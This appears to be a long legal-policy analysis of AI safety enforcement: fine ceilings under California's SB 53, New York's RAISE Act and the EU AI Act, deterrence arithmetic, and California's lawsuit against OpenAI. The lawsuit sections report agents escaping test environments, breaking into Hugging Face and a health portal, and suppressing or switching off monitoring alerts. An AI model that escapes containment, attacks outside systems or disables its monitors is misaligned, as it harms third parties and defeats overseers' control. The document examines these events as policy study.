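Some AI employees can already seek a reward under other laws. The SEC programme covers securities fraud, which could include misleading investors about a model's safety. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on behalf of the US government over fraud against it and keep part of what the government recovers. An employee might use it if a developer made false claims about its safety tests when selling a model to a federal agency. Both rewards would depend on harm to investors or the government, so an employee who reported a skipped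 test that endangered only the public would get no reward.

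## How large are the fines against developers' revenues?

A California court can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI earned about $1 million in revenue every 13 minutes. New York can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million, and the European Union caps fines at a percentage of a company's turnover.

### The ceilings in each law

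The penalty section of SB 53, as reproduced by Public.Law, sets the same $1 million ceiling for every kind of violation, including second offences and deliberate ones.

New York's maximum fine rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for each later one, under the New York State Senate's *Section 1427*, the penalty section of the amended RAISE Act. Articles written before the amendments give maximums of $10 million and $30 million, which no longer apply.

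Illinois wrote SB 315 from the same template, but the California and New York laws set different maximum fines for repeat violations. The Illinois maximum therefore can't be inferred from theirs and should be checked in the enacted text.

Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit exceeds €15 million once a company's turnover passes €500 million, so it sets the maximum for nearly every company that SB 53 treats as large. Article 99's higher limit of 7% or €35 million, which some papers cite instead, applies to banned uses of AI, such as social scoring.

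### How the American figures fell

The vetoed SB 1047 would have tied fines to the cost of training the model. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer whose model caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so these ceilings would have started at roughly $10 million and $30 million.

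SB 53 still had a blank space for the amount of the fine when the same committee considered it in July 2025. The committee's analysis described a compromise with three levels of penalty and a maximum of $10 million. The lowest level covered unknowing violations that endangered nobody, such as publishing a report late, and gave the developer 30 days to correct the mistake before it owed anything. The highest covered knowing violations that put lives at risk.

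By 5 September legislators had replaced the three penalty levels with a single ceiling of $1 million. Senator Wiener listed the new penalty among late changes to the bill, according to a hearing transcript published by CalMatters. His spokesperson told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. A few days later Wiener could not recall many of the details, and his staff said they could not say who had asked for which edit.

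The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, thought even $1 million was too much, objecting that a company might have to pay it for a "possible paperwork error". They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, but the final act has no correction period. In this one respect it is harsher than the July version, although a court could set a very small fine for a harmless slip. Anthropic, which supported the bill, listed monetary penalties among its merits.

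Critics compared the lower ceiling with the harms the act addresses. The San Francisco Public Press calculated that a $1 million fine for an incident that kills or injures 50 people comes to $20,000 per person. The comparison is a little unfair, because SB 53 penalizes a company for hiding the incident or breaking its safety plan, not for the deaths or injuries. Victims' families could still sue under ordinary liability law. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology, told the newspaper that even a low fine sends a message, because without a financial penalty "there's absolutely no reason to comply."

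New York followed a few months later. Last-minute negotiations replaced much of its bill's text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), and the amendments cut both of the bill's maximum fines by 90%, as Morrison Foerster reports. As late as September 2025, the San Francisco Public Press had thought that New York's bill had withstood the companies' lobbying better than California's. Private citizens cannot make up for the lower fines by suing, because the law gives them no right to sue under it, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.

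### What the ceilings are worth to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI told investors that its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. That is about $109 million a day, or $75,000 a minute. Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter was $16.96 billion, or about $184 million a day. Its revenue for all of 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026).

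| Developer and revenue | Time to take in $1 million | EU maximum | SB 53 maximum fines that would equal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company at SB 53's threshold: $500 million a year | 17.5 hours | €15 million | At least 15, if a euro is worth a dollar or more |
| Anthropic, 2025: nearly $4.6 billion (booked) | 1.9 hours | $138 million | 138 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026: $16.96 billion (booked) | 8 minutes | $2.0 billion, if a whole year matched this quarter | About 2,000 |
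| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026: $10 billion (figure given to investors) | 13 minutes | $1.2 billion, if a whole year matched this quarter | 1,200 |
| OpenAI, autumn 2026: about $50 billion a year (run rate) | 11 minutes | $1.5 billion, if a whole year matched the run rate | 1,500 |

The maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, and 0.01% of one quarter's revenue for OpenAI. New York's $3 million maximum for a repeat violation equals about 40 minutes of OpenAI's revenue or 23 minutes of Anthropic's.

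A run rate projects a whole year's revenue from a company's current pace, and it can be badly wrong. According to Dir.bg's *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара за тримесечие въпреки рекордните приходи* (2026), the $50 billion run rate that OpenAI gave in October was about $20 billion below the figure investors had heard a month earlier. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues are also not quite comparable. According to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them. Both problems are far too small to close the gap between $1 million and $1 billion.

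The EU's percentage cap also has a weakness, because it applies to the preceding year's turnover. If the Commission fined Anthropic in 2026, the maximum would be $138 million, based on 2025 turnover. Anthropic now takes in that much in about 18 hours. The maximum will rise in 2027, when it will be based on 2026 turnover. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.242 billion, according to ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026), and 3% of that alone is almost $1 billion.

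OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the quarter. A $1 million fine equals about 12 minutes of that loss, though one could argue that a fine hurts more when a company is already losing money. Anthropic has ample cash, holding $112.4 billion at the end of June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026).

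### When a fine is large enough to deter

A small fine can still deter if the company would gain even less by breaking the law. For a company that cares only about money, a fine deters when

p × n × F > G

where p is the probability that the company ends up paying, n is the number of violations, F is the fine for each, and G is what the company gains from the breach.

Suppose a developer has promised to run a safety test that would delay a release by one day, and the delay would cost it 1% of that day's revenue. At OpenAI's third-quarter rate of revenue, skipping the test would save the company about $1.09 million (G). If the court counted one violation, OpenAI would owe California at most $1 million, so it would save more than it paid even if it were certain to be caught and fined the maximum.

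A second violation changes the result only slightly. If OpenAI also falsely claimed to have run the test, it could owe $2 million, which would deter it only if the chance of paying were above 54%. If that chance were 10%, which may be too high for a breach that only insiders can see, the court would have to count at least 11 violations to deter OpenAI. It would have to count at least 19 to deter Anthropic, which would gain about $1.84 million.

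For a company at the $500 million threshold, one per cent of daily revenue is about $13,700, so a $1 million fine deters if the chance of paying it is above 1.4%. Because SB 53's maximum fine does not rise with revenue, it is a serious threat to the smallest companies the law covers but a weak one to the largest.

The cut from $10 million mattered in this example. The earlier maximum fine for a single violation would have deterred OpenAI if its chance of paying was above 11%, and Anthropic if its chance was above 18%. Under the EU's 3% limit, the chance needed to deter a company is about 0.09% whatever its size, because both the gain and the fine grow with revenue. This assumes that last year's turnover was similar to this year's.

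These figures assume the maximum fine, so they are the most favourable to the authorities. SB 53 scales the fine to the severity of the violation, and a court might not impose the full $1 million for one skipped test if nobody was hurt. The Commission must also consider how serious an infringement was and how long it lasted, and keep the fine proportionate, so it is very unlikely to set a first fine at 3% for a single skipped test.

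The gain is uncertain too. The developer may lose almost nothing if customers wait a day for the new model, but the delay could cost far more than 1% of a day's revenue if a rival releases a better model that week. Many safety tests also take longer than a day. A two-week delay at the same rate would cost OpenAI about $15 million, and California would have to prove 16 violations to fine it that much, even if the company were certain to be caught.

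The calculation also leaves out managers who obey the law because it is the law. SB 53 may work on them however small the fine. The size of the fine matters most when a company is under commercial pressure and tempted to treat the penalty as a cost of business.

### What counts as one violation

The total fine under SB 53 depends so heavily on the number of violations that the meaning of "per violation" may matter more than the $1 million figure. SB 53 does not define the phrase, and no court has yet had to define it.

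Suppose a developer skips one promised test for one model. It claims in its transparency report that it followed its framework, and repeats the claim in two blog posts. The model is in use for 90 days before the company finally runs the test. A court could count the violations in at least four ways:

- As a single course of conduct, there is one violation and the maximum is $1 million.
- By type, there is one broken framework and one false claim, for a maximum of $2 million.
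- By statement, the claim counts three times because the company made it in three places. With the skipped test, the maximum is $4 million.
- By day, the company broke its framework 90 times and made three false statements, for a maximum of $93 million.

Even $93 million is less than OpenAI's average daily revenue, but it is about 85 times what the company would gain in the one-day-delay example. It would therefore deter OpenAI even if the chance of having to pay were little more than 1%.

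The act penalizes a developer that "makes a statement" or "fails to report an incident", and these singular nouns suggest that each false statement and each unreported incident is a separate violation. The same goes for each missing document. A developer that repeated a false claim could argue that it made only one.

Violations of the framework are harder to count. The act penalizes a developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", which a company could read as one violation however many of its promises it broke. The Attorney General could answer that a company that skips a promised test for three models has failed to comply three times. Otherwise, a developer that had already broken one promise could break the rest without further penalty. Counting by model or by release seems the most sensible middle course, because the developer makes a new decision to go ahead without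 the test each time it releases a model.

Counting each day as a separate violation is the least likely reading of SB 53. Legislators usually write a daily penalty into the law when they want one, as New York's did with its $1,000 a day for developers that do not register, and SB 53 has no such wording. California's best argument for daily counting would be that an untested model endangers people for as long as it is in use, but a court could account for that by treating the violation as more severe.

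Finding many violations also doesn't guarantee a large total penalty, because a judge who thinks the state has counted a single mistake as 90 violations could award a small sum for each. But if the court finds only one violation, it can award at most $1 million, however serious the breach.

In New York, it is also unclear when a violation counts as "subsequent". If the state proves four violations in one lawsuit, the maximum would be $10 million if the last three count as subsequent, but $4 million if a violation is subsequent only when the company commits it after a court has found a first one. California's older Unfair Competition Law also sets penalties per violation, so an Attorney General who used it would face a similar problem in counting violations.

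### What a proven violation costs besides the fine

Defenders of SB 53 can fairly say that a company loses more than the fine. It must also pay lawyers, and its executives may have to spend weeks answering questions. A court judgment that it lied about safety could also drive away customers and investors.

In the formula, these losses add to the fine. If OpenAI has a 10% chance of being held to account for one violation, the total cost has to exceed about $10.9 million to outweigh the gain from the one-day delay. The fine accounts for $1 million of that, so the company would have to expect about $9.9 million in other losses. That is a large amount for legal fees alone, but a small one for a company that sells to large businesses.

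Losing a customer that spends $1 million a year would reduce Anthropic's revenue by the amount of the largest SB 53 fine. The Tribune reports from the company's filings that more than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million over the previous 12 months, and around 250 of those brought in at least $10 million. In 2025, nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue came from two customers, and the company warned investors that many of its largest clients had no long-term contracts and could leave.

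But customers who can leave will not necessarily do so. A bank that relies on a model for its software may not care whether the developer published its safety plan on time, and competing developers may have broken similar promises. These losses also depend on someone finding and publicizing the breach. A well-documented accusation in the press could do much of this damage without a lawsuit, so the state adds most where it can prove something that journalists could not.

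### Whether low ceilings were the price of passing the laws

Supporters can also argue that a law with low fines is better than a vetoed bill with high ones. SB 1047 drew formal opposition from 165 companies and organizations and never took effect. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called SB 53 a "watered-down" bill designed not to alarm industry critics. SB 53 passed the Assembly by 57 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8. Developers have had legal duties under it since January 2026, and the Legislature can raise the fines later without rewriting the rest of the law.

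It is hard to know how much the lower ceiling contributed. Legislators also removed the audits, narrowed the reporting duty and raised the revenue threshold, and any of these may have mattered more to the companies. The trade groups that wanted lower penalties did not endorse the bill after the cut. In his veto of SB 1047, Governor Newsom objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He also wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", which suggests he was not seeking small fines.

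Legislators in both states have voted for larger fines. Both houses in New York passed the RAISE Act with a maximum fine of $30 million, which was reduced in later negotiations over amendments. In the same week that California's Legislature passed SB 53, it voted to raise the maximum criminal fine for companies that break state antitrust law from $1 million to $6 million, according to Gibson Dunn's *California State Legislature Approves Increased Penalties for Antitrust Violations* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Vote to Increase Fines Under Antitrust Law* (2025) reports that Attorney General Bonta backed that bill.

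The antitrust bill also allowed a fine to exceed the ceiling, up to the financial loss the violation caused. A similar rule would help little under SB 53, because a skipped test usually causes no loss unless something later goes wrong. A ceiling based on the developer's revenue, or on what it gained by releasing the model early, would fit this kind of breach better. A revenue-based ceiling would also be easy to administer, since the state must already establish a company's revenue to show that SB 53's penalties apply to it.

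## What can attorneys general do beyond these laws?

SB 53 expressly offers California's Attorney General only a civil penalty, so he has to use older laws to get a court to stop a dangerous practice. California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a court can issue an injunction against anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in one. Public nuisance law lets a court order a company to end conduct that harms a whole community. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under both laws on 16 November 2026.

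In 2025, the California Attorney General's office gave developers some warning by issuing two legal advisories on how existing California law applies to businesses that develop, sell or use AI. *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies* cited both advisories that August.

### From the subpoena to the lawsuit

Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. On 30 September he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, and his office said it was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry complied with California law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

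California's attorney general can demand documents and testimony from a company without relying on SB 53. The state's Government Code gives the head of a state department this power before any lawsuit is filed. A company that refuses faces no immediate punishment, because the state must first ask a court to order compliance. The company can object that the request is too broad or covers privileged material.

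California alleges that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply", according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report that links to the complaint. In the complaint, the Attorney General accuses the company of refusing to give details about "the full universe of incidents" it knew of. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it had briefed the Attorney General's office several times, according to Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026).

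Based on the investigation, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. Under SB 53, loss of control alone did not require OpenAI to report any of these incidents unless someone was hurt.

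OpenAI reported these cases itself, and nobody has separately confirmed them as cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Some may have been trivial, so the figure does not mean that OpenAI's agents carried out 80 attacks. OpenAI told Myrow that it had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack, while the state points to the agents' entry into an Australian government health portal in June.

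By suing instead of only asking a court to enforce the subpoena, Bonta can seek the records through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. He can also ask for changes in how OpenAI works. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit might bring better safeguards and a fuller account of what happened. Myrow warns that the public may never get that account if the parties settle before trial. Even without a settlement, a judge could keep trade secrets and security details confidential.

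### Why the suit relies on older laws

The complaint's caption cites the UCL and the Civil Code section on ending public nuisances, but not SB 53. In his public explanations, Bonta has discussed OpenAI's conduct but not his choice of statute. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) quotes his newsletter, in which he wrote that the company "disregarded red flags and failed to keep its models secure".

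*Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) reproduces the passage of the complaint that comes closest to a documented reason. In it, the state argues that California's prohibitions on harmful conduct and deceptive business practices are not new, even if OpenAI's technology is.

The older laws also had practical advantages, though Bonta is not known to have cited them. Cal OES had already said that the attack did not have to be reported, which would have weakened a claim that OpenAI broke SB 53 by not reporting it. A claim that OpenAI broke its own framework would have raised the unsettled question of which document is its statutory framework. SB 53 would also have let him seek only a fine.

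### The unfair competition claim

The UCL covers three kinds of business practice, and a plaintiff needs to prove only one.

A practice is "unlawful" under the UCL if it breaks some other law. Courts say the UCL "borrows" that law, and in principle they could borrow SB 53. Suppose a developer's framework promises a biological-weapons test, and the Attorney General learns that the company plans to release a model without it. SB 53 alone would let him seek a fine after the breach. If a court treated the broken promise as an unlawful business practice, he could use the UCL to ask the court to delay the release until the company had run the test. The developer would probably argue that the Legislature chose a fine as the only remedy. But UCL remedies are added to those in other laws unless a statute expressly says otherwise, so the Attorney General would have the stronger argument.

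In the OpenAI case, the state claims that the company allowed its agents to enter other organizations' systems without authorization. If the state relies on computer-crime laws to show that this was unlawful, it will have trouble proving intent. Those laws generally punish people who knowingly break into a system, and OpenAI can argue that none of its staff knew of the attack or wanted it. The state could answer that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them anyway, but that wouldn't show that OpenAI knew an attack was under way.

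A practice can be "unfair" without breaking another law. One common test weighs the harm a practice does against its usefulness. Testing how well a model can hack is useful because a developer has to know this before release, so the state's case is stronger if it challenges how OpenAI ran the tests. In the complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes or omits safeguards from models while testing them, that agents could escape the test environment, and that OpenAI missed signs of their escape for weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

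A practice is "fraudulent" if it is likely to deceive members of the public. The state does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that any customer relied on a statement and lost money.

### How safety claims become evidence

To show deception, the state needs a public statement, evidence of what the company was doing, and a reason to think the difference would mislead people. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public it strictly controlled and constantly oversaw its experimental tests. The state can contrast this with OpenAI's admission after the attack, reported by NPR, that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Headwaters Wire reports a further allegation that OpenAI never put in place the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework.

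Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes more evidence from the complaint. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These disclosures are better evidence that the danger continues and that a court should act than they are of deception, since a company can honestly discover in October that a safeguard it described in June did not work.

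The UCL is in some ways easier to use than SB 53's ban on false statements. It has no exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith, applies to companies of any size, and isn't limited to statements about catastrophic risk. A company that honestly but wrongly told the public its test environment was secure might avoid a penalty under SB 53 but still lose under the UCL.

OpenAI could also argue that words such as "robust" are too vague to mislead anyone, and a judge may treat them as ordinary boasting. It could argue, too, that people do not choose ChatGPT because of how the company isolates its research models. The state itself alleges that OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The state takes those warnings as evidence that OpenAI could foresee the attack, but they may also help OpenAI show that it never hid the danger.

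NPR notes that much of the state's case comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. This makes SB 53 useful beyond its fines, because every framework and transparency report it requires is a public statement that a prosecutor can later compare with internal records. But using disclosures as evidence also gives companies a reason to disclose less. OpenAI voluntarily published some of the incidents that California now cites against it, and other developers may decide to publish only what the law requires. A court could reduce this effect by imposing smaller penalties on companies that disclose promptly.

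### The public nuisance claim

Public nuisance is a much older idea, typically applied to a factory whose fumes or chemicals harm the surrounding neighbourhood. Under California law, the nuisance must affect a community or a considerable number of people, and the interference with their rights must be substantial and unreasonable. A court can order the company to end the nuisance even if nobody has proved a financial loss.

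According to IBTimes UK's summary, California argues that the value of unsafe tests to society is outweighed by the damage they could do to companies, public bodies and internet users. The factory comparison fits these facts fairly well, because OpenAI ran a dangerous process on its own premises that harmed outsiders.

It is less clear that the harm was public. The agents mainly attacked one company and did limited damage there. The state therefore relies on the other incidents and on possible future harms, which according to NPR include attacks on power grids, hospitals and financial institutions. Judges are usually more cautious about ordering a company to prevent a harm that may never happen. If most of the 80 losses of control were minor, this part of the case will be weaker.

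Critics object that nuisance law is too vague for a company to know in advance what it forbids. Oklahoma's Supreme Court gave them some support in 2021, when it overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers because it did not think nuisance law covered the making, marketing and selling of lawful products. California's courts have been more receptive to nuisance claims. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld the liability of three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The complaint against OpenAI similarly alleges that the company "knowingly" tested dangerous models without enough protection.

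The Oklahoma court's reasoning would threaten a suit about ChatGPT more than this one. The opioid companies' product caused harm after they had sold it, while OpenAI was running its agents in its own tests. A developer doesn't need a detailed regulation to know that its software should not break into other companies' servers. The objection is stronger against the remedy, because nuisance law doesn't specify how much monitoring is enough.

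### What a court could order

The injunction matters most. California wants a court to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and use secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. The order must be specific enough for the company to follow and for a judge to enforce. For example, a requirement to keep tests of hacking ability physically disconnected from the internet would be easy to check, but an order to "test safely" would have the same weakness as a vague safety framework. A company that disobeys an injunction can be held in contempt of court, which carries its own penalties.

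A court order would also last longer than a company's promise. According to the complaint as reported by Headwaters Wire, OpenAI announced on 25 September that it was pausing the training of its most capable models, and the pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI may have had good reasons to resume, but it could decide to do so without anyone's approval, whereas under an injunction it would have to ask the judge.

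Abatement means removing the nuisance. In OpenAI's case it would largely overlap with the injunction. A court can also make a company pay for the removal, as in the lead paint case. Restitution under the UCL returns money or property that the company acquired through the unfair practice. It could cover subscription fees if misleading safety claims led people to pay them. It would not normally cover what Hugging Face spent dealing with the attack, because OpenAI never received that money. Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim for damages.

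Disgorgement would make OpenAI give up any profits the court finds it gained through the misconduct. That could be the largest sum in the case, or it could be zero. The state would have to show how much OpenAI earned because it tested its models cheaply or quickly, and OpenAI could point out that it is losing billions of dollars. The state's best reply would be that a product can be profitable even when the company is not.

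The civil penalties are at most $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. California has named two, the OpenAI Foundation, which is a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of them, the maximum would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is less than half of what SB 53 allows for a single violation, and OpenAI earns it in just over five minutes.

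Counting statements instead of incidents could produce a far larger sum. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), California proved that the company misled doctors and patients about the risks of surgical mesh implants. The trial judge imposed $1,250 for each misleading communication the company had circulated, including brochures and the instructions packed with the product. The appeals court upheld about $302 million for some 241,600 violations and rejected the argument that the sum was unconstitutionally excessive. But it struck out nearly $42 million for conversations between sales staff and doctors, because the state had no evidence of what the staff had said.

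The table applies three ways of counting to OpenAI. The first uses the number of incidents the state alleges. The other two assume, for illustration, that one misleading statement stayed on OpenAI's website for a year and that 100,000 Californians read it.

| What the court counts | Violations by each defendant | Maximum for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Days the statement was online | 365 | $1.8 million |
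| Readers of the statement | 100,000 | $500 million |

The last figure is more than four days of OpenAI's revenue, which makes it a far more serious threat than any likely fine under SB 53. It is also the hardest to obtain. Johnson & Johnson's misleading documents reached people who were deciding whether to have an operation, but most people who read a page about research security are not making a decision based on it. Johnson & Johnson was also liable under a separate false-advertising law that the caption of the OpenAI complaint does not cite. Judges have wide discretion over the amount, and the judge in the mesh case imposed half the maximum.

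### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI has so far answered mainly through the press. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told NPR that the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that all the major AI developers had found. The company also said that since the attack it had published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified affected organizations, strengthened the safeguards on its research systems and created a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court has ruled on the state's claims.

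OpenAI's complaint that it was singled out has some factual basis. NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta have both said their AI systems hacked into places they should not have. Johnson (2026) adds in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that organizations such as METR have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But a company that broke the law is not excused because others may have broken it too. The comparison would help OpenAI more if it showed that no developer yet knew how to contain such agents, since a court might then find it harder to call OpenAI's precautions unreasonable. The state could answer that a developer unable to contain a model can choose not to run the test.

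OpenAI's improvements since July could also help it. Courts issue injunctions to prevent future harm, so a court may see less need for one if the company has already fixed the problem. The court will want evidence of the fix, so the records that the state says OpenAI has withheld matter here too.

### Other suits and the federal inquiry

Other states have used similar laws against different conduct. Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, and reports penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure. Uthmeier is also trying to hold Altman personally liable, which could influence an executive who would be little affected by a fine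 on the company.

By mid-November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press. They allege that the chatbot harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and has coached people to kill themselves or others. OpenAI says it built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. Almost none of these alleged harms count as catastrophic risk under SB 53, so states must rely mostly on the older laws.

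Florida has gone further and asked a court to bar OpenAI from releasing new models without outside oversight. Lawmakers avoided that kind of control in the disclosure-only laws. Before a trial, a judge would probably hesitate to impose on one company a system that no legislature has enacted.

Myrow reports that fifteen other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records on the Hugging Face attack. Such a demand takes a state almost no effort and can protect ordinary activity logs that might otherwise soon be deleted. A company that destroys evidence after receiving one risks sanctions in any later case. These states can wait to see what California obtains before deciding whether to sue.

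Nonprofit organizations have also brought a suit against five AI developers. Private plaintiffs often have to meet requirements that an attorney general does not. Under the UCL, for example, they must have lost money or property because of the unfair practice, while the Attorney General can sue on behalf of the public before anyone has.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, is investigating the whole industry. Myrow describes the inquiry as following the Hugging Face attack, but Axios reported in September that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. An inquiry covering several developers would partly address OpenAI's objection that California has singled it out. But it could take years, and the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of its general ban. The FTC more often obtains an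 order on the company's future conduct and seeks penalties if the company breaks it.

### California's hold over OpenAI's structure

California also has influence over OpenAI because the company began as a charity. State attorneys general supervise charities and can object to a restructuring that might divert a charity's assets. In September 2025, when OpenAI wanted to restructure to raise money more easily, Bonta and Delaware's Attorney General, Kathleen Jennings, wrote to its board that the plan was "subject to review", according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*. They urged the company to "amplify safety" and reminded it that its charitable mission was to benefit humanity.

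Both attorneys general let OpenAI's plan go ahead in October 2025 after the company made commitments. The nonprofit would keep control of the business, and its safety committee could stop a model's release. On safety and security, the business's directors would have to consider the mission and not shareholders' profits. OpenAI also promised to stay in California, which makes it harder for it to escape the state's courts by moving.

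As written, these commitments go beyond SB 53 because they create a committee that can halt a release, though the committee is part of OpenAI. Bonta cannot make its decisions, but he can ask what it knew about the agents and what it did. He could also try to enforce the commitments if he found that the company had ignored them.

This influence also depends on OpenAI's unusual history. Bonta could negotiate because the company needed the attorneys general not to object to its reorganization. A developer that has always been an ordinary business does not need their consent to reorganize, so the state could not get the same promises from most of OpenAI's competitors.

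### What a permit would add

In the same month that California sued OpenAI, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered Waymo to take its driverless cars off California freeways immediately, after videos of a series of traffic violations spread online. Lansing reports that Waymo then withdrew its cars from highways in its other markets and gave no date for their return.

The DMV could act at once, without persuading a judge first, because a company needs its permission to run driverless cars on public roads. The company can contest such an order, but its cars stay off the road in the meantime. By contrast, the lawsuit against OpenAI came four months after the attack, and the company can keep testing models until a judge orders otherwise.

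A permit also gives a company a strong reason to answer an agency's questions fully, because the company can lose its business for misleading the agency. In October 2023 the DMV suspended the permits of Cruise, another driverless-car company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The DMV acted partly because it found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. OpenAI, by contrast, could allegedly respond to a subpoena with blog posts and redacted messages and continue working as before.

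The comparison has limits. Bystanders could film a Waymo car driving badly on a freeway, but nobody outside OpenAI could watch its agents leave their test environment, so an AI regulator with the DMV's powers would still have had to find out about the escape before it could act. Choosing a proportionate order would also be harder. The DMV could ban Waymo from freeways and leave it on city streets, while an official who suspends a model or a kind of research may not know which parts are dangerous. An agency that fears blame for an accident may be too quick to order a suspension, and a mistaken one could be very expensive.

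California may move partly in this direction. On 18 November, two days after Bonta sued, the state published recommendations for new AI safety legislation. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that they include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. An emergency power to suspend a dangerous test would give the state much of the DMV's speed without requiring every developer to get a permit first.

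### Whether a lawsuit can work quickly enough

These lawsuits can take many years. California sued Johnson & Johnson over mesh implants in 2016, won at trial in 2020 and was still defending the judgment on appeal in 2022. The lead-paint case began in 2000 and ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement. OpenAI announced a more capable model, Astra, less than two months after the Hugging Face attack, so a judgment that took as long as those cases would concern systems the company had stopped using years earlier.

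The state can ask for a preliminary injunction while the case continues. California's Supreme Court made these injunctions easier for public authorities to get in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983). If a law expressly allows the government to seek an injunction, and the government shows that it will probably win, courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut that presumption by showing that the injunction would cause it grave or irreparable harm.

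A case against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft shows how fast this can be. California and three cities sued them in May 2020, partly under the UCL, for treating their drivers as contractors. That August, a judge in the San Francisco Superior Court, where the OpenAI case is now pending, granted a preliminary injunction. But the order never took effect, because an appeals court suspended it during the companies' appeal. The appeals court upheld the order in October, and less than two weeks later voters passed a ballot measure that exempted the companies.

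OpenAI would have similar opportunities to delay. It could also argue that its case is much harder than Uber's, where everyone knew how the companies treated their drivers and the judge only had to apply the law. Before ordering OpenAI to adopt particular safeguards, a judge would need to know how its test environments work and why they failed, and the state says it still lacks much of that information. A judge could more easily justify an early order to preserve logs and report further escapes to the court than one that redesigned the company's research.

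A settlement could bring changes sooner. OpenAI might agree to outside monitoring to end the case, and the state could ask the judge to make the agreement an enforceable order. The terms would bind only OpenAI, although Myrow suggests that court-ordered changes could also influence its rivals. One company and one elected official would also negotiate those terms in private, without the hearings and public comment that normally precede a new law. That is a reasonable objection to relying mainly on lawsuits to set safety rules, but it is weaker when a company's agents have already broken into someone else's systems and the Legislature has given the state no other way to stop them.

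## What can the European Commission do that American states cannot?

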